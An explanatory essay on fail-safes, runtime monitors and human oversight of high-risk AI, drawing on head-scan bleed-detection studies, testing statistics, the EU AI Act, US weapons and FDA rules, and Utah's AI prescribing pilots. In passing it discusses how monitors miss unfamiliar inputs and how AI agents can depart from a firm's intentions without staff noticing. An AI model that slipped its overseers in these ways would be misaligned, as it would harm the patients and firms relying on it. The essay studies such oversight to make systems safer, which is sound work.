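# Fail-safes and human-machine teams for high-risk AI: deciding what a system needs, building it and testing it with people

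## What fail-safes and human-machine teams are, and why high-risk AI may need them

A high-risk AI system is one whose errors can seriously harm people's lives, health, safety or rights. European Union law also uses the phrase for a defined legal category. Engineers and regulators have two common remedies for such errors. One is a fail-safe, a mechanism that brings the system to an acceptable level of risk when it fails or leaves the conditions it was built for. The other is a human-machine team, in which people and a machine share a task, depend on each other's work and are judged by their joint result. Both are much older than AI. A train's air brakes clamp when the air line loses pressure, and airline pilots have shared the flying with autopilots for generations.

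### An AI that reads head scans

Bleeding inside the skull is an emergency, and a CT scan of the head usually shows it. Several companies sell software that analyses such a scan within minutes. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, describes a typical product. The software takes in the images, and sometimes a little clinical data, and produces a flag for a suspected bleed, a confidence score, an overlay marking its location and a pre-worded report. The radiologist keeps the authority to interpret the scan, change the report and sign it.

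Khoruzhaya, Sakharova and colleagues (2025), in *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection*, studied three commercial AI products in 67 Moscow medical organisations. ICH is intracranial haemorrhage, or bleeding inside the skull. Two expert radiologists reviewed 3,409 scans and found bleeds in 1,101. The software alone missed 45 of those bleeds and raised 293 false alarms. The radiologists on duty, who could consult the software's output, missed 12 and raised 4 false alarms. The software flagged all 12 bleeds that the radiologists missed, so no bleed was missed by both.

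That is weaker evidence than it seems that person and machine would work well together. With miss rates this low, chance alone predicts only about half a shared miss among 1,101 bleeds, so finding none does not show that the two make different kinds of mistake. The experts also had access to the software's results and the duty radiologists' reports, so the bleeds they were most likely to miss were those that both had missed. For 12 patients, the software gave the right answer but the radiologist's report did not include it. Consulting the output was optional, so some of those radiologists may not have looked at it.

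### Why testing alone cannot clear a learned system

Improving and testing software until it makes few enough errors broadly works for conventional software in trains or aircraft, because engineers write a specification first and then check the program against it. They can't check the software that missed 45 bleeds this way, because nobody can write such a specification for what a bleed looks like. Instead, engineers give a model many labelled scans, and training adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs match the labels.

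The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the bodies that advise the US government on science, treats the training data as the specification. That specification will always be incomplete, because no one can collect an example of every possible input. Safety then depends on assuming smoothness, roughly that an input lying between two training examples will produce an output lying between theirs. Engineers can prove mathematically that a network withstands some narrow classes of tampering with an image, but the methods do not scale to large networks, and it is unclear how to state formally that a picture contains a car.

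The remaining option is testing, but showing that failures are rare takes many tests. If a system has a failure rate *p*, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, so passing all *n* tests shows, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Detecting all 1,101 Moscow bleeds would have put the miss rate below roughly 0.27 per cent, or one in 367. Showing a rate below one in a million takes about three million cases without a failure, and the count has to start again if the model is retrained.

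The formula also assumes that the test cases come from the same mix as the cases in daily use. A system's operating conditions are the range of inputs, places and tasks for which its makers designed and tested it. Khoruzhaya and colleagues left out children, scans with contrast dye, poor images and cases where the software had a technical fault, so the figure of 45 misses does not cover any of those. The mix can change even within the stated conditions. The National Academies give the example of a medical imaging system that is trained on a university hospital's patients and is then used on military veterans or people in rural areas. Engineers call this mismatch distribution shift. In the Moscow programme, earlier studies had found that the accuracy of AI for chest X-rays and brain scans fell significantly when testers moved from stored images to live clinical work.

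Some failures on unfamiliar inputs are abrupt. For example, a robot's success at grasping objects can collapse when the scene or the shape of its gripper changes. Other failures stay hidden because the model has learned a shortcut. Developers found that a system for telling bears from dogs treated snow in the background as evidence of a bear, which a test set full of snowy bears would never expose. Accuracy can also decline gradually as inputs become less like the training data, leaving no clear point at which to set a limit. Training often sacrifices accuracy on rare cases to gain it on common ones, because this lowers the average error.

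More testing helps with much of this, but it isn't enough. Test results are valid only to the extent that the test data represent the unfamiliar inputs the system will meet after deployment, and the National Academies conclude that nobody can check this beforehand. Some errors will get through, at a rate nobody knows precisely, and something other than the model has to deal with them.

### Stopping safely, and having to carry on

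The head-scan software can stop easily by withholding its result. Suppose a runtime monitor, a separate component that can trigger the fail-safe when a limit is crossed, checks each scan as it arrives and the software's confidence score. If the scan comes from a child or the score is too low, the monitor withholds the result, and the scan waits in the ordinary queue as it would without the software. The withheld result is the safe state, the condition that a fail-safe aims for. Tombach, Krompaß and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm*, investigated a confidence score as this kind of threshold on 2,960 head scans.

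A monitor can err too. A confidence score is useful only if it is well calibrated, meaning that answers scored at 99 per cent are right 99 per cent of the time. Calibration is most doubtful for unfamiliar inputs. As the National Academies explain, a network learns only the features its training task required. A new kind of object that differs in some other respect may therefore produce the same internal pattern as a familiar one, in which case the monitor will not flag it.

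The safe state also carries risk. Khoruzhaya and colleagues cite an average of 5.9 hours in emergency departments between the order for a scan and the radiologist's final conclusion, and a patient whose scan goes back to the queue faces that wait. Whether a state is safe depends on the whole arrangement around the machine, so it can become unsafe without any change to the code. For example, if the hospital has cut its night staff because the software works so well, withholding the answer may no longer be safe.

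Other systems cannot easily reach a safe state. An aircraft in flight can't stop where it is, as a factory robot can, so its designers have to keep it flying through a failure. They use redundancy, such as several engines with separate fuel supplies and controls, or a simpler system that takes over when the sophisticated one fails. Engineers call this kind of design fail-operational. Cars fall between the two, since stopping is usually safe in a quiet street but dangerous in the fast lane of a motorway. When the backup is a person, the machine has to pass control to them. This is called a handover, and it takes time that a moving vehicle may not have.

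### People in the loop, on the loop and in a team

The same scan software can give a radiologist different roles. If it drafts a report that takes effect only after the radiologist approves and signs it, the radiologist is a human in the loop. If it moves suspected bleeds to the front of the queue by itself while the radiologist watches and can step in, the radiologist is a human on the loop. Hospitals use such tools both as reading aids and to reorder urgent work, according to *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*. When the software misses a bleed while reordering the queue, the patient may wait longer behind the flagged cases, and no one has approved the new order. *Keeping an Eye on AI* points to a further risk that users who rely on the flags will be falsely reassured by an unflagged scan.

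A team requires more than either position. Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming*, define teaming as a partnership in which humans and machines pursue a shared objective through interaction and communication. They say it involves much more collaboration than interaction through an interface. AIhub's *Robust human organizations lessons for artificial intelligence research and application* (2019) went further, arguing that people and AI together should function as a high-reliability organisation, one that runs hazardous operations with very few accidents, and that the AI should check the human team's behaviour for anomalies as well as its own.

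The case for pairing is strongest where people and machines err in different places. *Deep learning algorithm in detecting intracranial hemorrhages on emergency computed tomographies* compared one product with the radiology reports on 4,946 scans from 2020. The software missed 12.4 per cent of the bleeds and the reports missed 10.9 per cent. Many of the software's misses lay in two regions, the fluid-filled space around the brain and the area just under the skull cap, while 85 per cent of the reports' misses happened outside regular working hours. The machine's weak spots were anatomical, then, and the people's had more to do with the clock. (The reviewing neuroradiologist looked only at scans on which software and report disagreed, so a bleed that both missed never entered the count.)

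Pairing a person with an AI system fails if the person stops checking the system's work. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or its lack of a warning, instead of checking for oneself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes users overlooking problems that a system fails to flag and acting on its wrong advice. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in which physicians' diagnoses got worse as the AI assisting them became less reliable.

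Distrusting every flag is not a solution, though false alarms encourage it. In the Moscow sample, a third of the scans showed a bleed, and more than one flag in five was false. Only 10.5 per cent of the scans that Tombach and colleagues studied showed a bleed. At that rate, software with the Moscow error rates would produce more false flags than true ones. In Del Gaizo's 2026 survey, *Trust Calibration, False-Alarm Burden, and Self-Reported Vigilance Behaviors Among Radiologists*, radiologists reported a substantial burden of false alarms and highly conditional trust. A doctor who gets used to dismissing flags may dismiss a true one. A team needs calibrated reliance, which means accepting the machine's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *From model failure to system harm*, a 2026 article on healthcare AI, makes this the safety target. It draws on research finding that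 a clinician's presence is not enough unless they also have the knowledge, spare mental capacity, authority and opportunity to intervene.

### Bainbridge's ironies and the Pentagon's testing problem

Concern about the people who supervise machines predates machine learning. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge published "Ironies of Automation", which *The Illusory Normativity of Rights-Based AI Regulation* (2025) calls a classic and links to what people now call automation bias. Bainbridge argued that designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator the difficult part, the unusual situations for which they found no rule. Automation also removes the routine work that kept the operator's skills fresh. The operator therefore steps in rarely, out of practice and when the situation is difficult, and the better the automation works, the less practice the operator gets. A radiologist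 who has spent years confirming easy flags would be in this position when faced with a faint bleed of a kind the software detects poorly.

Armed forces face the same difficulty, and they also face an adversary. The US military hopes that pairing people with machines will both limit the risks of unchecked autonomy and make use of human judgement and creativity, according to *Trusted Partners*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. In October 2020 Michèle Flournoy, a former under secretary of defense, published "Building Trust through Testing" with Avril Haines and Gabrielle Chefitz. The paper is about test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), the work of showing that a system meets its specification and serves its purpose. Flournoy and her co-authors wanted speed as well as safety. According to CSET's summary, they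 argued that robust testing would increase trust in military machine learning and so bring it into use sooner.

The report lists brittleness, data availability and the integration of complex systems among the obstacles. According to CSET's account of the launch, the report asked the Defense Department for research in priority areas with industry and academia, a coordinating body for TEVV in the Office of the Secretary of Defense, and a risk-based framework for testing machine learning. A CSET news article from the time, *Former national security leaders want DOD to work more collaboratively on AI*, also lists a cross-functional team and new budget authority to buy testing tools among the requests.

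These proposals concern institutions and money. At the launch, two panellists who were not authors raised fail-safes and human behaviour. Ashley Llorens of the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory said that autonomous systems can be hard to test safely even on a test range, and that testers have to work out which fail-safes to build in. Jane Pinelis, then head of testing at the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, said that designers of tools for people must also consider how those people might behave. The Department of Defense has since published a guidebook on testing during development, *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), which includes calibrated trust and human-machine teaming among the areas where testing will be critical to avoid costly rework.

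### When a second check lowers the risk

Adding a person to a machine, or a machine to a person, does not reduce errors by definition. Take missed bleeds. Let *m* be the share of bleeds that the software misses, *a* the chance that the radiologist also misses one of those, and *b* the chance that the radiologist misses a bleed that the software flagged. The team's miss rate is then

*m* × *a* + (1 − *m*) × *b*.

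In Moscow *m* was 4.1 per cent, *a* was zero and *b* was 1.1 per cent. The total should be compared with *h*, the miss rate of the same radiologists working without the software, but the Moscow study had no such group. If *h* were 3 per cent and *b* were 1 per cent, a team using the Moscow software would miss fewer cases than a radiologist alone only if *a* stayed below about one half. Automation bias raises *a*, which cannot be worked out from separate measurements of the software's accuracy and the radiologist's skill.

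Studies of diagnostic AI do not always find a benefit. A team led by Cody Savage at the University of Maryland found that an AI triage tool for intracranial hemorrhage (ICH) improved neither radiologists' accuracy nor their reporting times, according to the trade news site AuntMinnie (*Does AI actually improve radiologists' diagnostic performance for ICH?*). In *Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage*, Pedrini and colleagues (2026) found that AI software at a university hospital was less sensitive and less specific than doctors still in training.

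Similarly, a fail-safe lowers the risk if it catches enough real failures and if entering the safe state, including on false alarms, does less harm overall than carrying on. Evidence is therefore needed to show whether a particular person or fail-safe lowers the risk of a particular system under the conditions in which it will work.

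## What laws and official rules require

Most official rules on high-risk AI require the builder to make a system that a person can correct, and sometimes require the user to appoint somebody suitable. They rarely require anyone to show that this person catches errors, although US rules for some medical software are an exception.

### The EU AI Act and the power to intervene

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, puts its heaviest requirements on two groups of systems. The first is AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment under EU law, such as many medical devices. The second is AI for certain listed sensitive uses, including recruitment, credit scoring and remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, for example by their faces). Head-scan software would normally fall into the first group, as a medical device. The Act calls the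 company that develops a system the provider and the organisation that uses it the deployer.

The current text of Article 14, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. This oversight mainly addresses risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists those requirements as risk management, data governance, documentation, record keeping, transparency, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 14 also lists five things, (a) to (e), that the system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

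Under item (a), they must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, and to monitor it for anomalies. For instance, a hospital would need to know if nobody had tested its scan software on children. Sometimes the provider lacks this information too. For *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank to turn the Act's requirements into questions for developers whose recruitment software uses another company's language model. They argue that these developers may struggle to get the technical details they need from the model's maker, and that missing details weaken oversight by the recruiters who use the software.

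Under item (b), overseers must be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, a possible tendency to rely too much on the output. This duty covers only awareness, and a radiologist can know about automation bias and still defer to a wrong flag. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans, and automation bias accounted for 45.5 per cent of the errors they made with AI assistance. The figure shows how common the problem can be, but not how much a warning would help.

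Item (c) is being able to interpret the output correctly, such as knowing what a confidence score of 90 per cent means. Item (d) is being free not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. A radiologist can do this easily with a draft report. It is harder when the software has already reordered the queue, because someone has to notice the bad ordering first.

Item (e) is the power to intervene, or to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it "in a safe state". This is the only one of the five items that involves a fail-safe, and a person has to trigger it. Under Article 15, on robustness, a provider may use fail-safe plans. Neither article expressly requires a runtime monitor that automatically withholds doubtful results.

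Bauer points out that Article 14 requires only that a human be able to override the system, not that one be present. The one exception is that nobody may act on a match from a remote biometric identification system until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If EU or national law considers this rule disproportionate, it does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum, where a false match can do great harm.

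The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think that the system presents a risk even when they follow the instructions, they must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. Suspension is also a fail-safe, but it works only as fast as the organisation can act. Otherwise deployers may organise the work as they like, so a hospital could formally comply while giving one well-trained radiologist far too many scans to check.

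### Late standards and later deadlines

None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The stated reason is that technical standards, official guidance and national authorities were late.

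Besides changing the dates, the amendment lets a provider keep selling a model without meeting the new requirements if at least one unit was lawfully on the market before the deadline and the design does not change significantly. A company with scan software on sale in July 2028 would have a reason to leave the design alone, even if a better interface would help radiologists catch the software's mistakes. The Commission can also limit some requirements, including those on oversight, for products whose own sector's law protects people at least as well, and it must specify those cases by 2 August 2027. Medical device law is eligible, so the final form of Article 14 for the scan software is not yet settled. Machinery has moved out of the Act's main regime, and the Commission must write matching requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028.

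The Omnibus also softened a general duty to make staff competent with AI. Companies must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but they don't have to guarantee any particular level. The stricter requirement in Article 26 still applies to the people who oversee the AI.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), published in May, cover which systems are high-risk but are not binding. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) warns that the exemption for some of the listed uses may be narrower than many providers expect. Guidelines on how to meet the requirements are to follow, so providers have to wait for details on what counts as effective oversight. In the meantime, Spain's AI agency, AESIA, has written its own guide to Article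 14.

Harmonised standards matter more in practice, because a provider who follows one is legally presumed to conform. Whoever writes the standard on oversight will largely decide what it means to oversee a system "effectively". On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman, the EU's watchdog for maladministration, asked the Commission to be more open about how these standards are developed (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

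### Weapons and "appropriate" human judgement

The AI Act does not cover systems built solely for military use. In the United States, the main rule is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023. The 2023 text requires designs that allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

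The directive does not require a person to approve each target. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks on such weapons, the US government explained that "appropriate" is a flexible term and that human judgement can consist of deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, without manual control. A commander who switches on a missile defence system for a particular hour and area has exercised judgement in this sense, even if nobody could stop an individual launch in time.

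The directive is more demanding about testing. Developers must verify and validate hardware and software and test the weapon under realistic conditions, including against an adversary who adapts. Tests must give sufficient confidence that the weapon will complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits its commander intended. A weapon that cannot do this must end the engagement or seek further input from the operator, so the directive requires a fail-safe as well as human judgement. Changes to the system after the initial operational tests require further testing. Trained operators must be able to understand the interface, which must show the system's status and give clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Senior officials review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, with exemptions for some defensive systems under human supervision.

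Realistic trials of this kind could produce evidence about operators as well as weapons, since trained crews take part. But the 2023 text does not specify how often an operator must recognise a wrong target. It is also internal policy, so the department can rewrite it without a vote in Congress.

No treaty specifically covers autonomous weapons. Governments have discussed them at UN talks in Geneva since 2014 without agreeing on one. A group of government experts has worked on elements of a possible instrument, under a mandate that leaves open whether it would be binding. The US and Russia have resisted binding rules.

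### Medical devices and proof about the pair

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) comes closest to asking whether a person and a machine do better together. In 2021, the FDA and the Canadian and British regulators published guiding principles for machine learning in medical devices. One principle is to focus on the performance of the "human-AI team", rather than the model alone, when a person is in the loop. The principles are not binding, but some of the FDA's device rules apply the same idea as a condition of sale.

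If software marks suspicious areas on an image for the doctor reading it, the manufacturer has to present test results showing that the software improves doctors' performance. A common design has a group of doctors read the same scans with and without the software. This compares the team's miss rate with the rate for radiologists working alone, which is *h* in the formula for missed bleeds. The Moscow study could not make this comparison.

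Software that only moves urgent scans up the queue comes under a different rule. Its manufacturer must show that the triage is effective, for example that doctors reach urgent images sooner, but not that doctors read those images any better. The required evidence therefore largely leaves out the risk that an unflagged scan will falsely reassure a doctor, even though the software may use much the same algorithm as a reading aid. Several products for detecting bleeding in the head entered the US market under this rule.

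The FDA also has general advice on human factors, the study of how people use equipment and where they go wrong. *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) recommends that manufacturers identify the tasks in which a user's error could cause serious harm, then watch at least 15 people from each distinct group of users carry out those tasks under realistic conditions. Such tests are good for finding a confusing button but too small to measure rare lapses well. If all 15 people succeed, the manufacturer can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that fewer than about 18 per cent of users in that group would fail.

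The rules compare as follows.

| Rule | What it demands of people | Proof that their intervention works |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | The deployer assigns competent overseers, who must be able to override and stop the system | No specific test |
| AI Act, remote biometric identification | Two people separately confirm each match, with exceptions | No specific test |
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate" judgement | Realistic tests of the weapon, with no required catch rate for operators |
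| FDA, software that marks findings | A doctor reads the image with the software's help | Readers must perform better with it |
| FDA, software that reorders the queue | A doctor reads the image later | Effective triage, but not better reading |

Bauer explains why the middle column is much easier to enforce than the last. An inspector can see that a company assigned someone and trained them. Whether that person would overturn a wrong answer is a capability the inspector can't observe until the system gives one.

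### Green and Elish on who takes the blame

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, thinks that rules of this kind can do harm. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveys 41 such policies, which assume that people can spot and correct an algorithm's mistakes. Green argues from research on human behaviour that people mostly cannot do so reliably. People defer to wrong advice, and when they do override an algorithm, they often override advice that was right. The policy then gives a false sense of security, which makes it easier for an agency to adopt an algorithm that it should have rejected. When the algorithm harms someone, the agency and the vendor can blame the front-line employee who was there to prevent it.

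It is harder to show that weak human oversight legitimizes AI systems than to show that the oversight is weak. That would require cases in which an agency would have refused a system if it could not have promised a human check. The draft EU guidelines do rule out one way of using oversight to justify a system. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, adding a person doesn't affect whether a system counts as high-risk, because it doesn't change what the system is for. A company therefore can't escape the Act's other requirements by having an employee approve each output. Green's objection still has force for high-risk systems, though, because Article 14 assigns human overseers the risks that the other requirements have failed to remove.

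In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish had already compared those overseers to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A human operator becomes a "moral crumple zone" when they take the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation at their expense.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and coolant escaped, while a light in the control room seemed to show that the valve had closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Another case is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at that altitude, stalled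 the aircraft. The operators made mistakes in both accidents, but Elish argues that public accounts focused on those mistakes and paid less attention to the designs that had made them likely.

The AI Act gives overseers some protection from blame. Its fines fall on providers and deployers, and Article 26 obliges deployers to give overseers training, authority and support. But the Act doesn't stop an employer from disciplining the person who approved a bad output, or a court from finding a doctor negligent. *AI's human in the loop means you*, an opinion piece (McClune, 2026), argues that people are also penalised for overriding the systems. A recruiter who stops to question a shortlist, for example, falls behind on the day's targets. If this is right, legal authority to override a system will have little effect on its own.

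### Doubts from financial regulators, and proposed repairs

In 2026 some regulators began to question human approval for a more practical reason. AI agents, which carry out chains of actions by themselves, can work too fast for anyone to approve each step. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, told a central banking conference in June that relying on a human in the loop for every agent action was "unlikely to be realistic". Breeden (2026), in *Agents of change*, raised the possibility of fail-safes such as market-wide circuit breakers or kill switches, which would limit or stop trading if faulty models caused a meltdown. Seers (2026), reporting for Reuters, called the speech a potential shift, after years in which the Bank had insisted that existing frameworks were sufficient. Firms had already challenged the human-in-the-loop concept because of the rise of agents, at roundtables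 summarised by the Bank of England (2026).

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, reached a similar view in a consultation report that month. The board notes that an agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps towards a goal and go wrong in any of them. At 30 seconds a step, a person would need 100 minutes to check a task of 200 steps, which would remove most of the reason for using the agent. Executives from both institutions had suggested in May that retaining overall accountability matters more, according to *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026).

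Article 14 never required people to approve every action, so these doubts don't contradict it, but they do make its weaker requirement harder to meet. The Board warns that an agent may depart from a firm's intentions without staff noticing or being able to intervene in time, and a stop button doesn't help someone who doesn't know they should press it. Overall accountability determines who answers for the damage afterwards, which may make managers more careful, but it doesn't detect the error.

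The Board still relies on human oversight. Its proposed, non-binding practices call for overseers with "sufficient ability, authority, and incentive to intervene". Article 26 does not mention incentive, and its inclusion here partly addresses McClune's complaint. The Board suggests measuring staff on the quality of their oversight decisions, requiring human approval only for high-risk actions such as payments above a certain value, and investigating anyone who always approves an agent's recommendations unchanged. That last check could mislead, because a person who approves everything may be overseeing a very good agent.

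Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, proposes fixing the oversight duty by considering the overseer's working relationships as well as the individual overseer. Drawing on sociological research into expertise, Banks argues that professionals' judgement depends on their dealings with colleagues, with the system's developers and with the people their decisions affect. AI can weaken these relationships, for example by giving a doctor a confident answer that leaves less reason to ask a colleague. The proposal is plausible, but Banks offers it as a theory and reports no trial in which such relationships helped people catch more errors.

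Green proposes instead that agencies be required to justify using an algorithm, and to produce evidence that the planned form of human oversight works, before they use it. The public could then review the proposal and reject it. This would bring government software closer to the FDA's rule for reading aids.

Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, suggests a contract instead, in which the provider promises to pay if its AI fails and its human backup does not rescue the work. The promise is cheaper for a provider whose people can step in, so it gives the customer evidence of their ability that a training certificate cannot. But the payment has to be large, because if the customer can prove only a share *θ* of failures, full compensation for a loss *v* requires at least *v*/*θ*. For a loss of €100,000 with half of failures provable, that is €200,000. A court may treat a payment of twice the loss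 as a penalty and refuse to enforce it. English courts allow such a sum if it is not out of all proportion to a legitimate interest of the customer. Keeping a capable human in reserve might count as such an interest, but Bauer knows of no court that has accepted this.

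## Deciding whether a system needs a fail-safe, a human team or both

The rules leave most of this choice to the people who build and buy a system. They can decide by asking four questions in order. What harm could the system do? How far can testing bound its failure rate? Can the system reach a safe state in time? Could a person notice and correct an error in time?

A prescribing pilot in Utah raises all four. On 5 October 2026 Nolla Health announced that the state had authorised its AI to issue first prescriptions for acne. According to ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), an adult patient verifies their identity, answers a questionnaire and scans their face from five angles. The app produces a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription within about 15 minutes, with no office visit.

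### Listing the hazards

A hazard is a condition of the system in which a harmful accident can happen, whether or not one does. *Safety*, a chapter of a textbook on software with machine-learned parts, gives the example of a delivery robot that drives too fast along the pavement while failing to recognise pedestrians.

Engineers look for hazards in two directions. Working forwards, they ask how each component's output could be wrong and what would follow. For the acne app, they might ask what happens if it mistakes another skin disease for acne, or if a patient does not mention that she is pregnant, since doctors avoid some acne creams in pregnancy. Working backwards, they start from a harm, perhaps one in an accident report on a similar product, and trace what could have led to it. Badly irritated skin might come from the wrong cream, or from the right cream with unclear instructions, which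 a better model would not fix.

They then rank the hazards by likelihood multiplied by severity. *Safety* says that rough categories such as "unlikely" and "very severe" are usually enough, but warns that no method is guaranteed to find every hazard. It also helps to write down a tolerable rate for each serious hazard, because answering the next question requires a number to compare with. For example, a clinic might accept avoidable skin irritation in one patient in 100, but an avoidable severe allergic reaction in no more than one in 100,000.

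A builder can sometimes see from the list how to remove a hazard altogether. Nolla's app offers only topical treatments such as creams and does not cover severe acne, the trade news site ASCO AI in Oncology reports in *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). Isotretinoin, an oral drug for severe acne, can cause serious birth defects, so leaving out oral drugs rules out one of the worst mistakes the app could make. The company says the app can also choose only from preapproved treatments.

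Making errors rarer doesn't necessarily make them less harmful. *Safety* uses an example from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, a pressure tank of flammable gas. Thicker walls make the tank less likely to burst, but if it does burst, the pressure may be higher and the explosion worse. A valve that releases gas when the pressure gets too high can make even a thin-walled tank safe. Improving a model's accuracy is like thickening the walls, and it can distract a team from adding a fail-safe like the valve.

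The National Academies describe eight basic steps in a safety assessment, from hazard analysis to certification. In the third, engineers choose remedies for every risk they have identified. A single system may therefore need a fail-safe against one hazard and a person to guard against another.

### How far testing can bound the failure rate

If tests show that a failure occurs at less than the tolerable rate, the system can act alone with respect to that hazard. The usual shortcut for judging this is the rule of three. After *n* independent trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*.

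The 3 comes from taking logarithms in the equation (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, where *p* is the failure rate and *n* is the number of trials. The logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. The rule also gives the number of trials a test needs. A tolerable failure rate of one in 100 requires 300 trials without a failure, and a rate of one in 100,000 requires 300,000.

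Utah's pilot has three stages. ABC News reports that two physicians independently review and approve every prescription for the first 100 patients before it reaches them. In the second stage, which covers up to 500 patients, the app issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. In the third, a physician reviews a 10 per cent sample each month, together with every case that involves an escalation or a side effect. (ASCO AI in Oncology gives a different timetable, with daily reviews in the second stage and weekly samples in the third.)

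If the physicians found nothing wrong with the first 100 prescriptions, the error rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent. After 500 reviews without an error, the upper bound would be about 0.6 per cent, or one in 167. That would be reassuring if the harm were mild irritation, but it would be almost no evidence about a reaction that should happen to fewer than one patient in 100,000.

To advance, the company needs 95 per cent agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. With five disagreements in the first 100 cases, it would meet the agreement target, but the 95 per cent upper bound on the disagreement rate would be about 10 per cent. The absence of serious harm in the first stage would also be weak evidence of the app's own safety, because two physicians would have screened every prescription.

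The bound also depends on the share of the app's errors that reviewers recognise, *d*. If they find no errors in *n* cases, the upper bound on the true error rate is 3/(*n* × *d*). If reviewers recognise half of all errors, the bounds for 100 and 500 cases double to 6 per cent and 1.2 per cent.

A low average error rate can also hide a dangerous exception. In an earlier Utah pilot, an AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions for 192 drugs. Physicians review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. If they found no errors in those 1,250 cases, the upper bound on the overall error rate would be 0.24 per cent. But if each patient had one drug and the cases were spread evenly, there would be only six or seven cases per drug. Six cases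 without an error leave an upper bound of 39 per cent, so the AI could handle one of the drugs badly and still pass. (The shortcut is inaccurate for so few trials, so the 39 per cent comes from solving (1 − *p*)⁶ = 0.05.)

Ordinary use by patients doesn't show how well a system withstands deliberate abuse. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, states that nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the Office after about three months. Over the same period, an outside team found potential vulnerabilities by deliberately attacking the system. The pilot was still in its first phase, in which a licensed practitioner authorises every request, and the Office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

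### Whether the system can reach a safe state in time

If testing cannot show that a system's failure rate is as low as the tolerable rate, the next option is a fail-safe. This requires an acceptably safe state, a way to recognise when to enter it, and enough time to get there.

The acne app's safe state is easy to find. Before a prescription goes out, the app can decline to prescribe and send the patient to a dermatologist, and there is no time pressure. Afterwards, the safe state is a patient who has stopped using the cream. A physician who reviews the second-stage cases once a week might take a week to notice a wrong prescription. That is probably acceptable if the cream merely fails to work, but far too long if it causes a severe allergic reaction.

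A car has much less time. The National Academies consider a vehicle whose vision system cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead. They recommend slowing down and moving closer, which may allow the system to recognise it. At 30 metres per second (108 kilometres an hour), the car would reach the object in 3.3 seconds. Braking hard on a dry road, at about 7 metres per second squared, it needs 30²/(2 × 7) ≈ 64 metres to stop. That leaves 36 metres, or 1.2 seconds, to start braking. An automatic monitor can react that fast, but a driver who has been looking elsewhere probably can't, so this hazard needs an automatic fail-safe even with a capable driver.

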